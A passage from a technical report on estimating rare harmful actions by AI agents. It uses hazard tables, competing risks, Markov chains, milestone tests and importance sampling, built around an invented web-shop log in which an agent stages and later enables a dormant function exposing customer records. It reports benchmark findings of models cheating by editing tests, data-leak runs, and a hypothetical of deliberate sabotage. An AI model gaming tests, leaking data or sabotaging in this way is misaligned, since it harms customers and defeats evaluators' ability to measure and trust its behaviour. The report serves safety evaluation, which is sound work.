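| 2nd | 32 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2/32 = 6.3% |
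| 3rd | 24 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/24 = 8.3% |
| 4th | 16 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/16 = 6.3% |
| 5th | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| All | 120 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10/120 = 8.3% |

A session leaves the risk set when the function goes live, the agent finishes its work, or the time limit cuts the session off. The six sessions with a blocked edit stay in the risk set and appear later in the column for finished work. A session cut off after its third enabling point counts only in the first three rows. The analyst does not discard it or record it as harmless.

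The hazards in the last column differ, but each depends on between one and four harms, so the differences could easily be chance.

If the analyst divided the single harm at the fifth point by all 40 sessions instead of the 8 that reached it, the result would be 2.5% instead of 12.5%, and the risk would falsely appear to fall over the session. Reports that list only the bad runs can lead readers to the same mistake. In the invented log, 60% of the harms occurred at the first two enabling points because more sessions were still running then, although the hazard was no higher than later on. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe episodes from 12 models and found that the first unsafe behaviour came within the model's first two turns in 54.7% of them. That figure alone doesn't show that the risk was higher at the start. To tell whether it was, a reader would need to know how many episodes,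 including safe ones, were still going at each turn.

### Endings that compete

Most of the 40 sessions ended without harm, and a session that has ended can't cause harm later. Bouke's model accounts for this by letting a run end at each attempt in one of three ways: the agent completes its task within its authority, stops safely (by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person), or causes an out-of-scope effect, which Bouke calls an escape. If a monitor can shut runs down, shutdown is a fourth ending. Each ending has its own hazard, written s, g, e and d, and their sum h is the probability that the run ends at that attempt.

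The probability that a run has ended in harm by attempt K is then

F(K) = Σₜ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to K

A run causes harm at attempt t only if it gets past every earlier attempt without ending and then escapes. The formula adds up the probability of this over all values of t.

For the web shop, the first enabling point contributes 10%. Eight of the 40 sessions end there, so 80% of runs continue, and the second point contributes 80% × 6.25%, or 5%. Seven of the 32 sessions at the second point end there, which leaves 80% × 25/32, or 62.5%, of runs. The third point contributes 62.5% × 8.3%, or 5.2%, and the last two add 2.9% and 4.0%. The total risk of harm is 27.2%. After the last point, 56.7% of runs have finished without harm and 16.1% are still going.

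The ten unfinished sessions previously left a range of 25% to 50% for the chance that a staged function goes live. The range is now 27% to 43%, because even if every run still going after the fifth point ended in harm, that would add only 16 percentage points. The chain rule gives 2% × 27.2%, or 0.54% per open session. This is slightly more than the 0.5% the analyst observed directly, because some sessions ended before any later harm could be observed.

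This calculation is called the Aalen–Johansen estimator. The analyst doesn't need to assume anything about how the hazards change from one point to the next, but must treat finished work as an ending rather than as a kind of censoring. If the 20 finished sessions were counted as censored, like the sessions that hit the time limit, the estimate would be one minus the product of the five (1 − eₜ), which is 36.6%. This overstates the risk by about a third, because it treats agents that finished their work as if they would otherwise have gone on editing the configuration.

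The same error occurs with patients. *Competing Risks and Their Impact on Treatment Efficacy Assessment* compares the two methods on 73 people treated for brain metastases, some of whom died before a tumour could regrow. Treating those deaths as censoring overstated the incidence of regrowth at 24 months by 9%. The higher figure can be read as the risk in a world where nobody died early only if death and regrowth are independent, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that this can't be tested with any data. Independence seems doubtful for agents anyway, because the sessions that finish quickly may well be the simple jobs in which the agent would never have needed the dormant function.

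The web shop's time limit could also bias the estimate. The limit is fixed in advance, as Bouke requires, but it is set in hours, while the table counts edits. A session that reaches the limit after two edits was slow. If slow sessions are the hard jobs in which agents take shortcuts, the sessions that drop out early are riskier than those that remain, and 27.2% is too low. A limit of five configuration edits per session would avoid this problem.

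### Constant hazards and a limit on attempts

If the hazards are the same at every attempt, the sum has a short form:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The bracketed term is the share of runs that have ended by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are harmful. In the web shop, e is 10/120 and h is 30/120, so a third of staged functions would eventually go live if sessions had no time limit. An analyst who leaves out the censored sessions gets the same 33% (10/30). If hazards are constant, this is a reasonable estimate of the eventual risk, but it is too high for a session with only a few edits. For five enabling points, the short form gives 25.4%, close to the 27.2% from the table.

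Bouke uses the short form to show that the ratio of escapes to completions doesn't determine the risk by itself. If e and s are both 0.01 and there are no other endings, the probability of escape within ten attempts is 0.0915. If both are 0.10, it is 0.446. Half of the runs would eventually escape in either case, but most of the slower runs are still going after ten attempts. Two agents with the same ratio can therefore have escape rates that differ about fivefold in a short test, even though the rates converge in a long one.

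An operator can also turn the formula round and ask how many attempts to allow. If the operator tolerates a probability ε of harm, the largest acceptable number of attempts is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

With a tolerance of 20% per staged function, the web shop could allow three configuration edits, which carry a risk of 19.3%. A fourth would raise the risk to 22.8%. With a tolerance of a third or more, no limit would be necessary. All this assumes the hazards stay the same once the limit is in force, but an agent that knows it has three edits left might change five settings in one of them.

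### Why the log must record safe stops

In the web shop table, every session that ended without harm ended because the agent had finished its work. But often the best thing an agent can do is stop and ask someone. If the log doesn't record this as a separate kind of ending, nobody can tell afterwards why a harm rate fell.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the task description. The "conflicting" version added a test that required a different result from an existing one. No honest solution can pass both, so an agent that passes has cheated, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that counts its calls and changes its answer. The agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

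GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase they could submit to end the run immediately and call for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

It is natural to conclude that GPT-5 now stopped before it got round to cheating. In Bouke's terms, g rose and e stayed the same. But the new option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat in the first place, which would be a fall in e. Both fit the published figures. As a simplification, suppose that GPT-5 made ten submissions, the most that the test allowed, with the same hazard at each. A rate of 54% then means a 7.5% chance of cheating per submission. The rate falls to 9% if that chance is unchanged and the model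 calls for help at 76% of submissions. It also falls to 9% if the model never calls for help and its chance of cheating drops to 0.9% per submission. (All of these are calculated here.)

Which explanation is right matters to anyone who uses the model without the option to call for help, or in a company where nobody answers the call. Cheating should return to 54% in those settings if only g rose, but not if e fell and the change lasts. About 91% of the runs would have ended in a call for help under the first explanation and none under the second, so counting those calls would have helped a lot to distinguish the two. Bouke notes that the benchmark didn't record them as an outcome.

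Other results from *ImpossibleBench* make it risky to assume that e stayed constant. On a set of shorter programming problems, a change of wording alone lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, looser instructions raised it from 54% to 66%. The phrase for calling a human came with new instructions, which could have had a similar effect. I suspect both explanations contribute, but we can't work out the proportions from the published rates.

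Hiding the tests from the agents also brought cheating close to zero. In this case, the drop clearly came from a lower yield (b in Bouke's e = a × b), because the agents could no longer make a shortcut work.

### Hazards that change during a run

The calculation for GPT-5 assumed ten equal hazards, but another figure from Zhong and colleagues suggests that this is wrong. Averaged over the models, cheating on the conflicting tasks rose only from 33% with a single submission to 38% with several, so most of the risk came with the first submission. Ten submissions with a hazard of 33% each would have produced a cheating rate of 98%. If all runs used ten submissions, the nine later ones carried a hazard of less than 1% each (calculated here).

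Two studies of a harmless task have measured such changes step by step, using far more runs than most safety tests. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on children's patience. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. An agent that waited to the end got two. The study covers 84,540 runs with eight models. Every run that didn't end early stopped at the same step, so the censoring is the kind the estimator requires.

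To prepare the data, Bogdanov and colleagues made one row for each run and step, up to the step where the agent took the marshmallow or the run ended. Each row records whether the event happened there. They then fitted a logistic regression:

ln(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, and the x terms describe the conditions of the run, such as the AI model or the instructions. An analyst with enough data could fit the same statistical model to enabling points, with one row per point.

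The hazard was 6.2% at the first step. Over the whole test, 17.6% of agents gave in, which implies an average hazard of about 0.7% at each later step (calculated here), roughly a ninth of the first. A constant hazard of about 1% per step would give the same total after 20 steps, but for a one-step run it would be only about a sixth of the actual risk.

The hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more patient, because some agents may be almost certain to take the marshmallow at once, leaving only the patient ones in later steps. The results from Bogdanov and colleagues give reason to suspect this. They told some agents to act as a child and others as an adult, and the odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times higher for those acting as a child. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku also had a low, nearly flat hazard, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral had a second peak late in the run. Estimating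 hazards separately for each model and type of task would show how much of a fall comes from mixing different agents.

A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), reports 19,200 runs of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The risk of giving in again peaked at the first step, at 12.5%. Agents that couldn't see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of giving in at each step. That effect disappeared in the larger study with eight models, so a hazard ratio measured on one model may not hold for another.

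Taking a marshmallow early is not a harm, and the models studied are small or old. Runs in these studies can also end in only one way besides reaching the horizon, whereas an agent in the web shop can finish, ask for help or be stopped by a monitor. The studies are good evidence that analysts can estimate hazards at scale if the log has a row for every step, but they don't measure how large the hazards are for dormant code.

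### Chains with memory

The hazards defined so far depend on how many decision points a run has passed. For longer chains, describing what the agent has already done may be more useful. An agent that has read a confidential file and can send email is in a different position from one that has only opened a public page, even if both are at step six.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built such a model for data leaks, in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. They describe an agent's position by three features:

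- data exposure, the most sensitive data it has accessed so far, on five levels from none to login credentials
- tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on four levels from reading files to using the network
- reversibility, whether someone can undo its actions fully, partly or not at all

The first two can only rise. Twelve rules map the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Accessing credentials counts as elevated, and then sending something irreversibly over the network raises the level to violated.

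Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated office and technical tasks several times each, for a total of 357 runs. They used 285 of these runs to estimate how often an agent at one level moves to another in a single step.

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
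| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The last column gives the hazards of a violation. To find the risk over several steps, one adds the probabilities of every route to a violation. Within two steps, an agent at the mild level can violate at the next step (13%), stay at mild and violate at the step after (74% × 13%), or move to elevated and violate from there (13% × 7%). The total is about 23.5% (calculated here). Over five steps, Dhodapkar and Pishori get 46.3%.

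The risk depends heavily on the kind of task. In research and communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging tasks, it was under 5% from every level. Averaging over all tasks can put the levels in the wrong order. Across all runs, the probability within five steps was higher from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%), because agents at the mild level were disproportionately doing communication tasks.

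Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. The term is too strong, because an agent at the mild level has leaked nothing and can still stop. That level only just qualifies, at 85.1%, and the threshold could as well have been 80% or 90%. The percentage is a forecast for these tasks, whereas in the web shop's chain nobody can undo the harm after the trigger.

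### Does every agent eventually violate?

Of the 357 runs in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study, 171 (48%) ended without a violation (calculated here from their figures for each type of task). These include 86 of the 90 system administration runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori nevertheless say that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised.

The claim follows from the model's states. Risk levels never fall, each level below violated has some chance of leading to a higher one, and there is no state for a finished task. A run can therefore end only in violation, and an agent that continues forever will eventually reach it. In Bouke's short form, s, g and d are all zero, so h equals e and the eventual probability e/h is 1 however small e is. At the critical level, where the hazard of a violation is 7%, adding a 7% chance per step of finishing the task would cut the eventual probability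 from 100% to 50%.

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents finish tasks and stop, and they recommend the probability over a limited number of steps instead. But the missing state for finished runs affects that figure too. A run that ends at step six adds no further transitions to the table, as if a time limit had cut it off. The 85.1% is therefore the risk for an agent that keeps working for five more steps. The risk is lower for an agent that may finish sooner. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids this problem by including two final states, success and failure, and modeling which one a run reaches first.

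The labels are a second reason for caution, because the software that assigned the levels could detect that an agent had sent an email after opening sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending its summary would still have committed a "violation". Dhodapkar and Pishori say that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks, where all 100 runs ended in a violation. Many of these tasks may require the agent to read something sensitive and then send a message, so that doing the job properly triggers the label. That would also explain why a smaller model, Claude Haiku, had the same 100% rate in a brief comparison.

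### Allowing for what happened earlier

The model also makes the first-order Markov assumption that the next move depends only on the current level, not on how the agent got there. A statistical test on the *SafetyDrift* runs rejects this assumption (p < 0.001). The model predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time using only the current level, 81.6% using the previous level as well, and 83.6% using the one before that too. Dhodapkar and Pishori consider the gain modest and keep the simpler version. That is reasonable for a quick warning but less reasonable for a published rate, because a bias that hardly matters in one step can build up over ten.

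In the web shop, this assumption treats "function staged, setting off" as a single state. But an agent that has just had an edit blocked may be about to try again, while one that has passed four enabling points without touching the setting may have forgotten the function. The analyst can split the state by whether an attempt was blocked and estimate a hazard for each group. Each estimate then uses less data, and forty staged functions are enough for perhaps two such groups but not for ten.

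How much the Markov assumption matters depends on what is being estimated. *Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality*, a study of COVID-19 patients, describes the Aalen–Johansen estimator as fundamentally dependent on it. The more recent *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (Vilsmeier, Schmeller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimator still converges to the correct value for processes with memory if it estimates the share of cases in each state at a given time, and if censoring is unrelated to the course of the case. The 27.2% for the web shop is a share of this kind, since all 40 functions are followed from the moment of staging.

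A forecast made in the middle of a run lacks this protection. If the operator finds a function that has been dormant through three edits, the analyst should re-estimate its remaining risk using only the sessions that were still open after three edits. The invented log has 16 such sessions, two of which ended in harm.

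## Testing from the middle of the chain

An analyst can estimate hazards from a log only if it contains at least a few harms. If a new model completes the web shop's chain in one open session in 10,000, observing ten harms would take about 100,000 sessions, and no operator wants to measure the rate by letting the agent harm customers. The evaluator can instead test the steps separately in a copy of the shop. Some runs start from the beginning, and the evaluator records how often the agent stages the function. Other runs start with the function already in place, and the evaluator records how often the agent enables it. By the chain rule, the product of the two shares is the probability of the whole chain, provided the agent behaves in the second group of runs as it would after staging the function itself.

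### What separate tests save

Suppose the operator can afford 400 test runs of an agent that behaves as in the invented log, staging in 2% of sessions and enabling in 25% of those. In 400 complete runs, the agent would cause two harms on average, and there is a 13% chance that it would cause none. If the operator instead uses 320 runs for staging and 80 for enabling, the agent should stage about six times and enable about 20 times. The relative error of the product is then roughly

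(relative error)² ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two steps and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. This gives an error of about 44%, against 71% for the complete runs. It would take about 1,040 complete runs to do as well. Staging gets most of the runs because it is the rarer step.

The saving grows quickly for rarer chains. If each of the two steps had a probability of 1%, 400 runs split evenly between them would be worth about 10,100 complete runs (all calculated here).

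The enabling runs must cover as much work as the rest of a real session. The 25% covers all the enabling points that follow staging. A test that ended after one configuration edit would measure only the 8.3% hazard, and the product would be a third of the true rate.

### Preparing the state

The enabling test needs a shop in which the agent has just staged the function. The function must be on the servers with its setting turned off, and the agent needs access to the live configuration and some remaining work that involves editing it. The agent also needs a conversation history, because a real session would have been running for hours by this point.

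*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to create such a starting point. In the first, a person writes a "golden" solution to the earlier steps. In the shop, an engineer would add the function and then give a fresh agent a task such as changing the delivery charges. In the second, the evaluator resamples from runs in which the model itself completed the earlier steps. The evaluator would save the code, the servers, the conversation and the agent's notes whenever the agent stages the function, and start each enabling run from a randomly chosen snapshot.

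The golden state takes little effort to create, and it is available even if the agent has never staged anything. But it usually comes with a tidy prompt in which every rule was stated recently. An agent three hours into its work may have only a summary that omits the prohibitions. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, such summaries made loss of control far more common.

Snapshots preserve such details, but there may be few snapshots. With six stagings, the 80 enabling runs would start from only six states. If the starting state largely determines what the agent does next, the 80 runs provide little more information than six would.

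Evaluators can also compromise by editing the conversation so that the agent seems to have written the function itself. Jaipersaud and Creager did this on a small scale by inserting a one-token choice into a model's output. The agent can then see what it supposedly did, but the evaluator has to invent the agent's reasons.

### Forty failures and two bounds

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this approach to agent testing as the "milestone method" in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), to find out whether agents could, for example, acquire resources or set up their own infrastructure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results for one task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each had ten runs from a prepared state at the start of each milestone, and each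 model failed all forty of its runs. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability that a complete attempt would succeed.

Forty complete runs without a success would give a much weaker bound. With a uniform prior, meaning that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the upper bound at the same level is 1 − 0.025^(1/41), or about 8.6% (calculated here), which is roughly 230 times as high.

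The gap is easiest to understand without a prior. An agent that succeeds in 8.8% of complete runs has a 2.5% chance of failing forty in a row, so forty failures rule out any higher success rate at the 97.5% level. If the forty failures are instead spread evenly over four milestones, the worst case they don't rule out is an 8.8% success rate at each milestone. The probability of passing all four is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600 (calculated here with the method in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*).

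Phuong and colleagues' bound differs from this one because it uses a different prior. Uniform priors on separate milestones also let an evaluator make an agent look safer just by dividing the task more finely. Before anyone has run a test, the 97.5% bound for the whole task is 34% with four milestones and 0.8% with ten (both calculated here).

Raising 8.8% to the fourth power requires three assumptions. The first is that the agent can succeed only by passing the four milestones in order. The second is that an agent that reaches a milestone on its own is no more likely to pass it than one the evaluator put there. The third is that no hidden property of a run makes the agent succeed at all four.

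Without the last assumption, the whole gain can disappear. Suppose some runs pass every milestone and the rest pass none. Each milestone test then succeeds exactly as often as a complete run would, so forty failures again rule out only probabilities above 8.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result by Bishop and Povyakalo for software that fails only when all its components fail. If the component failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

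### Routes that bypass the milestones

Højmark and colleagues tested the first assumption on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o did most of the tasks, and GPT-3.5-turbo did some easier ones. For each task, they did 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone.

The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent had submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. The success rate of the complete runs then fell within the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. But when only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

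The estimates were too low because the milestones describe only some of the ways to succeed. A person can fill in a crossword or fix several bugs in many different orders. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be larger for complex real-world tasks, where no one can list every solution in advance.

A safety test that misses a route to harm underestimates the rate of harm, which is the dangerous kind of error. In the web shop, the agent could also add the function with its setting already on. If it did so in 0.3% of open sessions, the true rate of harm would be 0.8%, but multiplying the staging and enabling rates would still give 0.5%. The evaluator can test each known route separately and add the results. It may be better to use a milestone that every known route must pass, such as "the shared code contains a page that returns customer records without a login". The prepared states must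 then include pages that are already switched on, in the same proportion as agents create them.

When the agent failed at a milestone every time, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among several actions the model proposed. If the expert chose the i-th most likely proposal, they assigned the step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). This is at most one half, even if almost every proposal would have worked, so ten easy steps in a row would get at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and correlated little with the true success rates.

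### What a record without successes can certify

The bounds so far apply to a single complete attempt, but a deployed agent gets many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculates what a record of failures (a "clean sheet") implies for a campaign of B attempts. Here, an attempt is one try at the next step, or one decision point in the web shop. The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

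If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can complete k steps only with k successes in a row. If it keeps all its progress, the successes can be far apart. With p₁ to p_k as the probabilities of the individual steps, the two bounds are

P(chain completed) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × … × p_k, if a failure erases all progress

P(chain completed) ≤ C(B, k) × p₁ × … × p_k, if the agent keeps its progress

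There are B − k + 1 places where k consecutive successes can fall among B attempts, and C(B, k) ways to choose k of those attempts. Each bound is the sum of the probabilities of all the possibilities in its count.

Dormant code belongs in the second case, because a function stays in the code when the agent passes up a chance to enable it. Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a 1% chance of happening per attempt. An agent that starts over after every failure has about a 1% chance of completing the chain within 100 attempts, while an agent that keeps its progress has a 26% chance. An operator who deletes unreleased code after every session moves the agent towards the first case.

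An evaluator can also use the bounds to work out how many tests are needed. The table gives the number needed to certify, at the 97.5% level, that a two-step chain has at most a 1% chance of being completed. The tests are divided equally between the two steps, and the agent must decline or fail in every one. The figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Attempts in deployment | Failure erases progress | Agent keeps progress |
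|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 tests | 246 tests |
| 100 | 366 tests | 2,594 tests |

In the invented log, 100 decision points correspond to only about 16 open sessions. The gap widens for longer chains. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a chain of four steps, with a million attempts and a tolerated risk of one in 10,000. Their certificate then requires about 1,200 tests if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't.

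They also prove that no valid method can do much better for rare risks. With four steps, a tenfold increase in attempts eventually requires 1.8 times as many tests if every failure erases all progress and ten times as many if none does. A checkpoint after the second step gives a factor of 3.2. The agent may still be unlikely to complete some stretches between checkpoints within the allowed attempts. The best test plans divide nearly all tests equally among the steps in those stretches, so a stretch of three steps gets three times as many tests as a stretch of one. A short stretch that the agent will almost certainly complete within the allowed attempts needs hardly any. If some steps are certain to succeed, such as an automatic release, the evaluator may need fewer tests, because the agent uses up attempts on those steps each time it starts over. In an example with 100 attempts and six steps,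 three of them certain, the number of tests falls from 78 to 63.

At a tolerated risk of 1%, the forty failures in the 2024 record cover up to 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start. (A simpler proof, which does not need a computer, gives a limit of 169.) If the agent keeps its progress, the same failures cover only ten.

The guarantee holds only if the agent does not skip steps or take another route and, after any possible history, is no more likely to take the next step than it was in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the tests and the deployed agent the transport assumption, and state that the tests do not check it. The assumption can fail if prepared states differ from natural ones, if the agent improves with practice, or if several attempts share a hidden cause. The risk of a campaign can therefore be calculated from the tested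 probabilities, but the calculation is not evidence that those probabilities apply to the deployed agent.

The certificate is also useless for an agent that sometimes takes a step, because the evaluator can't certify anything after a single success in the tests. The agent in the invented log enables the function at 8.3% of enabling points, so it would almost certainly do so at least once in 123 tests. The evaluator has to estimate such an agent's rate instead.

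### An agent that did not choose the first step

Shared hidden causes are a particular problem for propensity tests. A capability test measures whether an agent can do the next step, and how it got there may matter little. But an agent that staged a function may have had a reason, and the same reason may lead it to enable the function. An agent that an evaluator places after the staging step has no such reason.

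The invented log could have arisen as follows. In ten of the 2,000 open sessions, the agent decides early to get the function running in the live shop, and always takes both steps. Across the other 1,990 sessions, it stages the function 30 times as a test aid and never enables it. The evaluator, who doesn't know this, repeats all 2,000 sessions with the function already in place.

| | Sessions | Staged by the agent | Enabled after the agent staged it | Enabled from the prepared state |
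|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to do both | 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Not disposed | 1,990 | 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 1,990 |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 10 of 40 = 25% | 10 of 2,000 = 0.5% |

The true rate is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The evaluator multiplies 2% by 0.5% and gets 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the true rate. With only 200 prepared runs, the evaluator would have a 37% chance of seeing no enabling.

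Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the extreme version of this case. Suppose a share r of campaigns succeeds at every step and the rest always fail. A two-step chain then succeeds with probability r, but multiplying the success rates from separate tests of each step gives r². If r is 1%, that estimate is 100 times too low.

More generally, let s be the probability that a particular run stages the function and e the probability that the same run would enable it from the prepared state. Then

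true rate − product of the averages = covariance of s and e

The product is too low if runs that tend to stage also tend to enable, and too high if they are less likely to enable. The second case could arise because an agent that wrote a test aid knows what it is for and may leave it off, while an agent that finds an unexplained function might switch it on to see what it does. For deliberate sabotage, though, a positive covariance seems much more likely.

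Snapshots taken after the agent has done the staging itself largely solve this problem. A language model chooses its next action from the text in its context, so an agent restored with its full context, including any plan it has written, should continue as the original might have. In the example, ten of the 40 snapshots would contain the plan, so if each snapshot were restarted equally often, the agent would enable the function in 25% of runs. This fails if something is missing from the snapshot, such as reasoning that the model's provider doesn't release or a message from another agent. Because the snapshot fully determines the outcome in this example, restarting each one five times would give no more information than restarting it once.

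If the agent never stages the function in the tests, the evaluator has no snapshots to start from. The upper bound on the rate of staging still applies to the whole chain, because a chain that begins with staging can't occur more often than staging does. After 2,000 runs without staging, this bound is about 0.15% at the 95% level, by the same rule as for sessions without harm. It is much higher than the product would be, but it doesn't depend on how agents behave in a prepared state. It would be sensible to publish both the bound and the product.

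### Subset simulation and splitting

Engineers have long multiplied conditional probabilities to estimate rare failures. In subset simulation, they define a series of nested events, ending with the failure. They estimate how often a sample that has reached one level also reaches the next, and multiply the results. If a tenth of the samples pass each of five levels, the estimated probability of failure is one in 100,000.

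Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI models in *SCARCE*. Their method scores each sample by how close its internal representation is to those of known failures. It keeps the highest-scoring tenth, randomly changes those samples to generate new ones that score at least as high as the lowest in that tenth, and repeats the process. They estimate that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling would need ten million for an error of 10%.

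Unlike hand-picked milestones, this method can't overlook a route to failure if the levels are thresholds on a single score and failure is the highest one, because a sample must then pass every level to fail. But the score must capture the failure itself. For jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), Wang and colleagues had to use labelled examples to correct for the difference between the score and actual failure.

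Two tests of the method estimated how often an image classifier misreads slightly altered handwritten digits, and how often a jailbreak succeeds per turn of conversation when a given share of users attempts one. In the second test, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average where at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be larger. The conversations had several turns, but neither test involved an agent using tools. The method would also be slow with agents. At 20,000 samples per level and ten minutes per session, one level would take 139 days of running time (calculated here).

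Multilevel splitting is similar. The evaluator starts many samples, discards those furthest from the event, copies the rest, varies the copies and continues. Restarting the web shop's agent from snapshots of its own stagings is a simple form of this.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often a model's most likely next token is a particular token when the input is random. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method worked with the model's internal activations instead of text because activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts. It was usually less biased than the strongest alternative, but an evaluator who worries mostly about missing a danger might still prefer the alternative because it tended to overestimate.

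These tests used transformers with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and each event was a single token. Parulekar and Liu state that the tests don't cover failures that develop over several generation steps, and that the method can't certify a model as safe.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling starts each run from the beginning, so it needs no prepared states. The evaluator changes the model so that it causes the harm more often. To correct for this change, the evaluator weights each run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

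Suppose the altered agent stages the function in 50% of sessions instead of 2%, and enables it in 50% of those instead of 25%. It then causes harm in 25% of sessions. Each harmful session has a weight of (2%/50%) × (25%/50%), or 0.02, so the estimate is 25% × 0.02 = 0.5%, the original rate. The altered agent takes the first step itself, and the weight accounts for everything it writes before the second.

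The weights are also the method's weakness, because they multiply over every token the model produces. If the altered model makes each of 10,000 tokens just 0.1% less likely than the original, the weight of that run is about 22,000 (calculated here). A few such runs can dominate the estimate, and if the sample includes none of them, the estimate will probably be too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this by training the altered model to produce the event more often while penalising it for departing too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its probability was below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient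 as direct sampling, including the computation used for training. For events this rare on GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar models.

Yang and colleagues were motivated by agents that delete databases or leak data, but they tested generated text rather than chains of tool calls. They suggest training could target a necessary part of the harm if the whole is hard to describe. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, this part could be the delete command. In the web shop, it could be the edit that turns the setting on. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator may not be able to use it.

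Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, generate rare outputs without training a second model. They cut a finished text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. They then reweight the results to recover the original probabilities. They used a small model trained on children's stories and estimated, among other things, how often it writes something very hard to read. A natural extension would be to restart an agent at a random point in its session, but the environment would also have to return to that point. The method may also miss very rare events. Yang and colleagues tried it on events with probabilities below about one in 100,000 and found none.

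## Using the rate to compare models and forecast incidents

An operator can use a harm rate to compare two models or to forecast how many incidents a future deployment will cause. When the analyst multiplied each rate by the number of opportunities in the log it came from, the result was ten harms for every unit. A new model or deployment changes the number of opportunities, and the comparison or forecast then depends on the unit.

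### When training changes the denominator

Suppose a developer trains the web shop's agent further, and the operator runs the new version in another 2,000 open sessions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Functions staged | 40 | 8 |
| Functions switched on | 10 | 4 |
| Harm per first step taken | 25% | 50% |
| Harm per open session | 0.5% | 0.2% |

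Measured per first step taken, the agent now looks twice as dangerous, at 50% rather than 25%, although it caused fewer than half as many harms in the same number of sessions. Both rates are correct, but they describe different sets of functions. The agent creates the functions in the denominator, so training changed the denominator as well as the number of harms.

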